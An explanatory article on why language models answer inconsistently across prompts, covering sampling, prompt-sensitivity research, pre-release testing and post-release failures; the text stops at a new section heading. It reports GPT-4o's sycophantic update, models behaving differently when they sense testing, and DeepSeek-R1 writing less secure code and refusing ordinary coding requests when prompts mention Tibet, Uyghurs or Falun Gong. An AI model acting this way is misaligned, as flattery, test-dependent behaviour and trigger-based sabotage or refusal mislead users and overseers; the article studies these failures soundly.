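# Inconsistent behaviour of AI models across prompts, and failures discovered after release

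## How a model's reply depends on its prompt, and how models are tested before release

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They behave less consistently than ordinary software. A model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the user rewords it, asks it again, or raises it late in a long conversation. Developers test for faults like these before they release a model, but they miss some. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a fairly harmless one, a tendency to mention goblins and gremlins that spread through several of its models before anyone found the cause. Other faults did more damage, and nobody has established what caused some of them.

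### From prompt to reply

The prompt is everything the model receives before it replies, which usually includes a good deal that the user never sees. The model handles it as a sequence of tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. From that sequence it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which runs to tens of thousands of tokens or more, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

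p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Here z(v) is the score of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, an adjustable setting. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again to get the next token.

The network gives each possible next token a probability, and a separate step with its own rules chooses among them. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, therefore warns against describing this as "predicting the best next word". Aboulalaâ pictures the choice as a line cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. In sampling, a dart lands on the line at random, and the piece it hits is the next token. The temperature, T, resizes the pieces before the throw. At T = 1 they keep their lengths, and below 1 the long pieces grow while the short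 ones shrink. As T approaches 0, the longest piece comes to fill the whole line and the choice is no longer random, which engineers call greedy decoding.

Developers leave some chance in token selection because greedy decoding tends to produce flat text that falls into loops. But sampling from the full list of tokens can pick implausible ones. If those hold 3% of the probability between them, a 500-token reply will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. According to Aboulalaâ, chat products mostly compromise by sampling from only the most likely tokens that together hold about 90 or 95% of the probability.

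Suppose the two most likely first tokens of a reply are "Yes" at 51% and "No" at 49%, and adding a comma to the question reverses those figures. Under greedy decoding, the reply changes from always beginning with "Yes" to always beginning with "No". Under sampling at T = 1, "No" only goes from 49% of replies to 51%. A low temperature therefore makes a model more repeatable on one exact prompt, but it also makes small differences between prompts more likely to produce opposite answers. With either method, the model computes every later token from a text that includes the first one, so an explanation that follows "No" will usually support that answer.

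Near-ties like this occur. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran identical prompts under greedy decoding on different hardware set-ups. In one run, the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total, and different set-ups add in different orders. Rounding moved the probability of "know" by about three percentage points.

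Near-ties between the top two tokens are also rare, at least where they have been counted. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) compared ordinary greedy decoding with a faster method that should give identical text, using 300 prompts and replies of 100 tokens. The typical gap between the top two scores was 3.0, which makes the leading token about twenty times as likely as the runner-up. Wherever the two methods diverged, the gap was 0.023 or less, which puts the odds between the two tokens closer than 51 to 49. Only 1.1% of positions had a gap that small, or about one per reply. 94% of the fast replies matched the originals token for token, and two thirds of the rest later shared a run of eight tokens with the original again.

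Changing one token in a reply can change the final answer or only the phrasing, depending on where the token falls. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) examined replies from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, token by token. At each position they swapped in the other likely tokens, let the model finish the reply many times, and recorded the final answers. They found many "forking tokens" where a swap changed the outcome, although they had expected most swaps to change only the phrasing. Asked for the British head of state, a model that writes "The current year is 2021" goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, while one that writes 2024 names King Charles. That fork makes sense because the answer depends on the year, but other forking tokens were punctuation marks. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until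 token 34, when the probability shifted abruptly to a wrong answer.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, found a similar unevenness in Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They measured the entropy of over a million tokens. Entropy is how widely the model spreads its probability across the possible next tokens, and it is zero if one token is certain. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. The top fifth were above 0.672, roughly the entropy of a 60-to-40 choice between two tokens if the logarithm is natural. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which set the direction of the argument. A long reply therefore has many points where it could have gone differently, though most of its tokens are nearly certain.

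### What the prompt contains

The user's message is often a small part of the prompt. OpenAI's documentation of its message format lists five roles for parts of a prompt: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier turns) and tool (results from a tool such as web search). When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to prioritize them in that order. The developer message contains what most people call the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the conversation and that users usually can't see.

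Settings add to or change the text the model receives. ChatGPT users can pick a personality, and OpenAI's help page shows how each one answers the same question, whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket. The "Efficient" answer begins "Possible but limited", while the "Friendly" answer includes the phrase "a fuzzy chaos gremlin who enjoys smacking at balls for treats". Saved memories and custom instructions work alongside the personality and can override it. Changing the personality also affects existing conversations, so the model may receive different instructions with the next message in an old chat than it did with the last one.

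The wording of a prompt can also affect which model replies. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, point out that OpenAI documented GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sends each request to one or the other. The router chooses partly by how complex the request looks and by what the user explicitly asks for.

### Three meanings of "inconsistent"

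People use the word for at least three things.

- **Different answers to the same prompt.** Sampling is the ordinary reason and rounding a lesser one. To measure it, a tester sends the identical prompt many times.
- **Different answers to equivalent prompts**, which differ in wording or layout but ask for the same thing. Prompt sensitivity is the amount by which the output changes when the meaning of the prompt does not.
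- **Different conduct in different contexts**, such as careful answers under one system prompt and careless ones under another. Some of this is intended, as with personalities. It is a fault when a trigger, some word or topic that should not matter to the task, sharply changes what the model does.

To separate the effect of wording from that of sampling, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) used deterministic (greedy) decoding, so that each wording had a single answer. Rewording still changed whether the answer was correct for up to 23% of questions. For some of these questions, the probabilities may have been nearly even, such as 51% to 49%, so that a tiny shift changed the answer. Greedy decoding alone can't distinguish these from questions where the new wording changed the probabilities substantially.

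It is also not obvious which prompts are equivalent. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small open models the same pairs of sentences with instructions that stressed agreement, contradiction or missing information, and the models' answers about the pairs changed. A user might well regard all of these prompts as the same question. Users can also mistake different prompts for identical ones. Someone who types the same words on Monday and Friday believes they have repeated a prompt, but if a new memory was saved in between, the context has changed.

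### How training shapes behaviour

Post-training turns a model that has only learned to predict text into a useful assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model to imitate good responses written by people or earlier models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal may reflect whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users, and the developer decides how much weight each gets. These adjustments change the same model that answers every other kind of prompt, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, their effects are not guaranteed to stay within the conditions under which a reward applied.

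### Behaviour as a rate

Because a model's replies vary, the question "does this model do X?" can rarely be answered yes or no. The answer is usually a rate, the share of replies that show the behaviour, which depends on the mix of prompts and on random sampling for each one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a prompt x for a behaviour B as the probability that a reply sampled for x shows B. A tester can estimate it by sampling many replies to x and calculating the fraction that show B. Jones, Tong and colleagues found that many prompts have elicitation probabilities below 1% but above zero, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that the model refuses nearly every time.

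Suppose every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing some bad behaviour. A test with 1,000 prompts and one reply to each has less than a 10% chance of catching it, but a million replies after release will contain about a hundred cases. Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts while released models answer billions a day, so a test can miss a failure even when its prompts are perfectly typical of real use.

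Suppose instead that one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour every time and the rest never do. The overall rate and the chance that the test catches the behaviour are the same as before. But in the first case a tester could find the problem by repeating any prompt often enough, while in the second, repeating the wrong prompt would never reveal it. The average rate doesn't show this difference, so elicitation probabilities are also useful.

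Testing at scale also requires a grader, a model or program that labels each reply to determine which ones count. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade conversations with OpenAI's models and reported the results as cases per 100,000 turns. They note that these rates are based on the grader's labels, which may be wrong.

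### The usual tests before release

OpenAI's account of its checks is unusually frank because the company wrote it to explain a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, covering areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. They measure average ability on those questions well, but a benchmark that asks each question in only one wording can't measure how much a model's answers change with the wording. Safety evaluations work similarly, and staff with a particular harm in mind often write the prompts. At OpenAI, the safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as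 suicide and health, and did not include a test for flattery.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model and adapting the attack along the way. It can show that a failure is possible, including one that no existing test covers. It is a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter that failure, because red-teamers specifically look for prompts that cause it.

Then staff try the model out in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks", where they can notice things nobody has written a test for. Finally, in an A/B test, a small share of users get the new model, and the company compares its ratings and usage with the old model's. The test uses real users' prompts, but the company sees only what its metrics record.

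Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, the benchmark results looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the benchmarks and the A/B test and released the update. The testers' impressions, though vague, were the most informative evidence, because the model's fault was sycophancy, which a test of user approval was unlikely to reveal.

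Williams and colleagues argue that the industry uses its tests both to find out how a model behaves under extreme pressure and to estimate what it will do in normal use. Prompts that suit the first purpose are poorly suited to the second, because they vary too little and are deliberately harder than real ones. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which is called evaluation awareness. When this happens, good test results may not carry over to real conversations after release.

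A failure that gets past all this is unexpected, in that the testers did not foresee it, but it may or may not be hard to explain. The switch from "know" to "have" would baffle a user, yet Yuan and colleagues could explain it fully. Other behaviour, like the goblins, is unexplained at first and understood later. The GPT-4o failure was neither entirely unexpected nor, at first, fully explained. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy beforehand, and a week after the release it offered an "early assessment" that several changes to training "may have played a part". A failure is still unexplained only if people have looked for the cause and not found it, and a puzzled user's report rarely shows that.

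## Rewording, reformatting and repeating the same question

Testers measure prompt sensitivity by keeping a task fixed, changing how the prompt presents it, and comparing the scores. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, which varies only features irrelevant to the task, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and reports the gap between the best and worst results. The largest gap was 76 percentage points, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that reviews this research.

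A year later, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues studied wording rather than layout. They evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test items in all, and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. This is a problem for anyone who picks a model from a leaderboard, because the usual tests use only one wording.

Sadrieh cites work by Cao and colleagues on Llama-2-chat, a family of models from Meta, in which the larger model was no more consistent across wordings than the smaller one. The version with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) had a higher average score than the one with 7 billion, but its standard deviation across wordings was also slightly higher, at 0.156 against 0.133. The larger model's best and worst prompts were 45.48 points apart.

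### One character between the examples

Test prompts often open with a few worked examples, each a question with its answer, to show the model what kind of reply to give. Testers separate the examples with a new line, a comma or a hash sign, chosen more or less by habit. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separator characters on MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to mathematics, and changed nothing else. The gap in scores between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Google's Gemma-2-9B. A tester could rank any of these models first by choosing the character.

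Llama-3.1-70B, almost nine times the size of the 8B version, scored higher but was no more robust to changes in the character separating the examples in a prompt. On a set of common-sense questions, the gap between its best and worst scores was 40 points, compared with 29.1 for the smaller model. GPT-4o had the widest gap on MMLU, scoring 78.59% with "@" between the examples and 32.97% with "?".

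The gap between best and worst scores is a harsh measure, because a single bad case can set it and it can only widen as testers try more characters. GPT-4o averaged 69.30% over all the characters, with a standard deviation of 8.80. Its score with the question mark is four standard deviations below that average and accounts for more than half of the variance. Without that score, the standard deviation would be a little under 6 points, which is still large for a change in punctuation and enough to reorder models with similar scores. But GPT-4o's 45-point gap mostly reflects a sharp drop on the question mark, which comes close to being a trigger in this setting.

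Su and colleagues looked for a cause in attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current computation. In a task that required the model to look something up among the examples, they found that good separators were associated with more attention to the tokens needed for the answer. When they stated in the prompt which character separated the examples, Qwen2.5-7B gained 14.2 points on MMLU. Both results suggest that with a poor separator the model has trouble identifying where one example ends and the next begins. If the prompt doesn't name the separator, a new line or an exclamation mark is a good choice.

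Adding more examples did not solve the problem, although Su and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given hundreds of examples became much less sensitive to their order. All the models in the separator study date from 2024, so the gaps may differ in size for models of late 2026.

### Differences that an average hides

A model can get the same score with two wordings of the same questions and still answer many of them differently. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right with each wording. The 20 errors may fall on the same questions both times, in which case the wording did not affect which answers were right. If they fall on entirely different questions, the wording changed whether the model was right on 40 of the 100.

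Sadrieh tested four models from two families and found that one phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variability on individual questions came from the interaction between phrasing and question, meaning that a phrasing helped with some questions and hurt with others. The share was above 70% on ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Searching for the best prompt for a whole task therefore has limited value, since that prompt will still be a poor choice for some of the questions.

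Comparing wordings question by question exposes these changes. Liu and Chu's *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) does this with PromptSensiScore, a measure adopted from earlier work. A question's score is the share of all pairs of its wordings in which one wording gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. The model's score is the average over all questions. With 12 wordings there are 66 pairs. If the model is right with nine wordings and wrong with three, 27 pairs disagree and the question scores 0.41. An even split gives 36 of 66, or 0.55, the highest possible score with 12 wordings. A question that the model always gets wrong scores zero, just like one it always gets right, so the score is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

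Chance can also inflate this kind of measure. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, regardless of wording. If a tester samples one reply per wording, the replies to any two wordings will still differ in correctness 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). To avoid counting that as prompt sensitivity, the tester has to sample each wording many times or use greedy decoding, which has its own problems when tokens are nearly tied.

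### How much of the effect comes from the marking

Some of the measured sensitivity may come from how testers mark the answers. Many tests use a simple rule, such as checking whether the reply is the letter "B". A model that writes "The second option is correct" has chosen the same answer but gets no credit. If a new wording leads the model to answer in full sentences, its score will drop even though its choices are the same.

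GPT-4o's result with the question mark makes this a serious possibility. It scored 33%, when guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25%. The model can score 78%, so the question mark did not remove its knowledge of history. Either it misread the prompt or it gave replies that the marking rule could not credit, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The attention result is some evidence for misreading, because marking happens after the model has replied and can't affect the network's internal activity. But that result comes from a different task, and Su and colleagues can't look inside GPT-4o.

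The objection is stronger against Liu and Chu's measurements. They recorded the probability that the next token would be the letter of the correct option, using 12 templates that they treated as equivalent. One template begins "Could you provide a response to the following question" and stops after the list of options. Another has the same opening but ends with an instruction to reply with A, B, C or D. A model might sensibly begin its reply to the first with "The" and to the second with "B", and the measure would record a large difference even if the model picked the same option both times.

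This may also explain one of Liu and Chu's odder findings. They calculated how much of the variation in the next token's score came from the template and how much from the question itself. In nine of their 11 models, the template mattered significantly more. This is less alarming than it seems if the template largely determines whether a reply starts with a letter at all, because we should then expect the template to matter more.

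How much this matters depends on who uses the answer. A person can understand "The second option is correct", so for that reader the drop in score is a measurement error. A program that expects a single letter will fail on the same reply, which is a real reliability problem for a company that runs it. The marking can't explain some results, however, such as the change in attention and recent tests in which models miscount objects in a picture.

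### Why rewording changes the output at all

Liu and Chu's main aim is to explain prompt sensitivity mathematically. A network turns the prompt into lists of numbers, called hidden states, and recomputes them layer by layer until the last layer produces the scores for the next token. Let h0 and h1 be the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning at some layer, and p(y|h) the probability of the correct answer's token y. If the two states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent, gives

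log p(y|h1) − log p(y|h0) ≈ g · (h1 − h0)

Here g is the gradient, which describes how fast the log probability changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then sets a ceiling on the difference:

|log p(y|h1) − log p(y|h0)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h1 − h0‖

The ceiling is low if the output barely responds to changes in the hidden state (small ‖g‖) or if the two prompts produce nearly the same hidden state (small ‖h1 − h0‖).

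Networks that classify images tend to bring similar inputs together. Liu and Chu trained one, ResNet-101, and found that pictures of the same class moved closer to each other through most of the network. They then ran their 12 templates through 11 small language models, each with at most 4 billion parameters, using 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to keep the ceiling low. Liu and Chu conclude that language models scatter prompts with the same meaning and have to learn each one separately, with no guarantee of learning them all equally well.

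Liu and Chu tested whether the distance causes the sensitivity by running one prompt, replacing its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from an equivalent prompt, and letting the network continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability between two prompts was 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability if the logarithm is natural. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 (a factor of about 2) three quarters of the way through.

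This is weaker evidence than it looks, because copying part of one computation into another is bound to make the results more alike, whatever made them differ. When the copy is made at a later layer, fewer layers remain in which the original prompt can influence the result.

The mathematics has gaps too. A high upper bound allows a large difference but doesn't guarantee one. If the gradient is perpendicular to the line between the two states, the first-order change is zero however far apart they are. The approximation is also good only for states that are close together, but the central finding is that they end up far apart. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation may introduce errors in a function this complex.

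The contrast with image networks is also weaker than they suggest. For ResNet they scaled every vector to length 1 before measuring distances, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 shows that they did not do this for the language models. Hidden states in such models usually get longer from one layer to the next, and longer vectors are further apart even if the angle between them stays the same. This growth may explain some of the scattering.

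Liu and Chu compared different kinds of edit on a set of open-ended instructions. Typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. A typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the sequence intact. This fits with work by Aissi and colleagues, reviewed by Sadrieh, which found that models grouped prompts by shared vocabulary more than by shared meaning. The main text and appendix of Liu and Chu's paper give opposite answers on whether replacing words or shifting their positions has the larger effect.

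The account doesn't predict which answers a rewording will change. That also depends on how close the leading answers were beforehand, since a shift that reverses a near-tie can leave a clear lead intact. The account also doesn't explain why a question mark did so much more damage to GPT-4o than other characters.

### Training models to depend less on wording

Some remedies work without changing the model. A developer can search for a prompt that works well, ask the model the same question in several phrasings and combine the answers, or correct for the model's bias towards certain answers. The developer can estimate that bias by replacing the question with "N/A" and seeing which answer the model is most likely to give. All of these remedies require extra work or computation for each new task, and Sadrieh points out that the sensitivity returns as soon as the developer stops using them.

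One way to try to make a model respond more consistently to reworded prompts is to train it on several phrasings of each instruction. Each training example produces a gradient, a list of small adjustments, up or down, to every parameter in the model. Sadrieh compared the gradients from different phrasings of the same examples and found that for 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Standard training averages the adjustments, which cancels out about a fifth of their total size.

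Sadrieh developed two methods to reduce this cancellation, so that the update keeps more of what most phrasings have in common. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest changes, finds which direction has the majority, and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose three phrasings change a parameter by +3, +2 and −1. The ordinary average is +1.33, while Prompt-TIES drops the −1 and gets +2.5. Prompt-DARE discards changes at random instead of by size, enlarges the rest to compensate, and then follows the same steps.

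When training could change all of a model's parameters, these methods cut the variance on individual questions by nearly half, with little loss of accuracy. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the typical swing from one phrasing to another fell by a bit less than 30%, so most of it remained. Simply training on more phrasings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that is right more often and one whose answers depend less on the phrasing.

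Two other approaches target the inconsistency more directly. Consistency training penalizes a model when its output probabilities differ between phrasings. Contrastive training pulls the hidden states of equivalent prompts together, which should help if Liu and Chu's account is right. Neither reliably reduced the variance in Sadrieh's tests, and their gains did not carry over from the training tasks to new ones. Sadrieh attributes the contrastive method's results to its aligning the hidden states by answer label instead of by prompt. If so, the experiment did not properly test whether bringing equivalent prompts together helps.

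There is also reason for caution about Sadrieh's own methods. Large studies of similar techniques for training a model on several tasks at once found that ordinary training did equally well once researchers tuned it properly. Sadrieh cites these studies and responds by comparing the new methods with several competitive alternatives.

### Ignoring changes that should matter

A model can also respond too little to its prompt. Su and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Webson and Pavlick in which models performed well even when the instructions were nonsense. Also in 2022, Min and colleagues found that worked examples improved results even when their meaning was irrelevant to the task. The models apparently picked up the format of the task and made little use of what the text said.

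Measures of prompt sensitivity can give good scores to models that repeat the same answer when the question changes. A model that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question has a PromptSensiScore of zero, the best possible, because no rewording changes its result. The same goes for a model that recites the usual solution to a well-known puzzle after someone has changed the numbers. A fair test therefore has to include edits that change the right answer as well as edits that don't, and give credit only when the model gets both right.

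### Getting easy questions right every time

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of current models that combines rewording with repetition. It contains 544 prompts that most people find easy, in families of four, each made up of an original prompt and three variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Changing the objects can change the right answer, so a model can't succeed by giving the same answer each time.

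Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the top five answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. But a single try doesn't show whether a model would succeed again. Two other measures describe repeated attempts. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

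pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The two move in opposite directions as the number of attempts grows.

| Chance of success on each attempt | At least one of 4 (pass@4) | All 4 (pass^4) | All 16 (pass^16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96.1% | 85.1% |

If a model has a 50% chance of being right on each independent attempt, it scores about 94% on pass@4, which requires at least one correct answer in four attempts, and about 6% on pass^4, which requires all four to be correct. pass@k suits tasks where someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a computer program that can be tested. pass^k matters more for a user who asks once and trusts the answer, because it measures consistency.

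For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues extended both measures to whole families. The top five models all scored 100% on family pass@4 but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) on family pass^4, which requires consistent success.

How good a score of 85.8% is depends on how many correct answers in a row it requires. According to Faisal, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in total. *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, also refers to 16 correct answers in a row. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes the rule more loosely, as getting all four variants right across repeated attempts.

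The number of answers per family changes how the scores should be interpreted. If a family required only four correct answers, independent errors at 96 to 98% accuracy would give scores of 85 to 92%, close to what the top models achieved. Their errors would then seem to be scattered by chance across the test. With 16 answers, independent errors would give only 52 to 72%, and the models did far better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families.

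The wrong answers from the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were concentrated in a small share of families. Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try, so 100 families with 16 answers each would contain about 35 wrong answers. If these fell at random, about 30 families would have at least one. Astra failed the strict test on only 7.6% of families, an average of between four and five wrong answers in each. It was therefore wrong nearly 30% of the time on those families and close to perfect on the others. It is unclear from this average whether one variant fails on every attempt or all four fail occasionally. When repeats of the same prompt get different answers, sampling is the likely cause, though the software that runs the model can contribute.

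These percentages are estimates. The measure concerns four attempts, but Faisal reports that the testers sampled each prompt six times. The usual method is to take every possible choice of four from the six answers and calculate the share that contain no error. There are 15 such choices. If a prompt has five right answers and one wrong, five of the choices contain no error, so the prompt counts as one third of a success. Astra's score seems to have been calculated this way, since 92.4% of the 136 families is 125.7, not a whole number.

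The other models did worse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got everything right in 73.7% of families, and the weakest of the 18 models did so in 18.6%. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

None of these figures is an error rate for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues selected the prompts for difficulty. They tried each original prompt four times on each of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This removed questions that models never get wrong, which presumably make up much of ordinary use. The filter could still keep questions that models rarely get wrong. A question that all five models answered correctly 98% of the time would have a one in three chance of staying in the test.

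People also get some of the prompts wrong. At least three of four human raters had to answer each original prompt correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The leading models scored higher, also on a single attempt. Only repeated attempts by people could show whether they are more consistent than the models, as the name of the test seems to imply.

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, though only 58% of the prompts included an image. Rojas attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% to miscounting objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. If a model has misread the picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts.

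Rojas also warns that small error rates add up when a model carries out a task in many steps. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and the errors are independent, a task with 23 steps will fail more often than it succeeds. In Humanity's First Exam, Astra's errors are concentrated in a few kinds of question. This helps a user who keeps asking about something the model handles well, but it doesn't remove the risk in long tasks, because a task with many different steps is more likely to include one that the model handles badly.

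## Words, topics and long conversations that change a released model's behaviour

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam clustered in a small share of the question families, so something in those questions probably causes them. For several released models, people have identified the input that causes the problem, such as a place name, an emoji that doesn't exist, a string left over in the vocabulary, or the length of the conversation. Finding the input is often easier than explaining why it has that effect, and some of the explanations are still guesses.

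### Political words and insecure code

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers and that anyone can download. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests in which the American security company changed the model's system prompt in ways unrelated to the coding task. Every version began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", to which CrowdStrike added who the code was for, where that customer was, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

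CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks, covering ten areas such as databases and cryptography, with 121 versions of the system prompt. It sent each combination to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 replies per model. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 of the replies as a check, and compared with those grades, the grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

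With no trigger words, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases, against 16% for a Western competitor, according to Cyber Daily. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. Mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure, but CrowdStrike gives a rate only for the Tibet trigger.

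In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek's R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. R1's written reasoning for these requests often contained a detailed plan for the program, sometimes with snippets of code, but the reply was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

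Chance can't plausibly explain refusals on that scale, but the Tibet figure is less certain. CrowdStrike collected 250 replies for each version of the system prompt, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If the replies were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That would be decent evidence from a single comparison, but CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the baseline. Three or four of them should show such a gap even if no phrase had any effect. The company doesn't describe its significance test or any correction for this problem. Its broader claim about Tibet may rest on more data, perhaps 3,000 replies, since the list of phrases suggests that each place or group appeared with about a dozen kinds of customer.

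The published comparison also changes two things at once, because the baseline prompt mentions neither Tibet nor a control system. CrowdStrike's list includes the control system without Tibet, but does not give the result. Evidence from other models suggests that the control system had little effect. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) set nine coding tasks in eight industries, including power grids and nuclear reactors, and checked the code from six models with two automatic scanners. The scanners flagged 14.0% of programs from neutral prompts, 13.2% when only the terminology changed and 11.4% when the prompt had a full industry setting. None of the differences was statistically significant.

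R1 was one of those six models, but it produced code for only 43% of the prompts, or about 327 programs. The scanners flagged roughly six of these (1.8%), too few to show whether an industry setting affects R1. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran also capped replies at 2,048 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it writes any code. They didn't test any political words.

Mistakes by CrowdStrike's grader are less of a worry. If the grader errs equally often with and without the trigger, its errors will shrink the gap between the two rates. They could create a gap only if the trigger words also influenced the grader, for example by appearing in code comments.

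In a follow-up experiment, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community, with accounts and an administrator's page. The application worked but had no real login checks, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35% used weak password protection or none. CrowdStrike says that a website for a football fan club had much milder flaws, but it gives no counts for that comparison, which makes this experiment harder to weigh than the earlier one.

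CrowdStrike offers a hypothesis about the cause but says it lacks the information to test it. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the party line. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to write bad code. It suggests that R1 learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that the association spread to unrelated work. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. A more mundane possibility is that training to refuse these topics sometimes only partly works, so the model gives a careless answer instead of refusing.

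CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's replies. This model's bias was often more extreme than R1's. Unless Llama already had the same bias, it must be able to pass from one model to another through ordinary text.

The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, described the experiment in September, two months before CrowdStrike published the details. The OECD counted the experiment as an incident because such flawed code could cause harm if someone used it.

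### The emoji that doesn't exist

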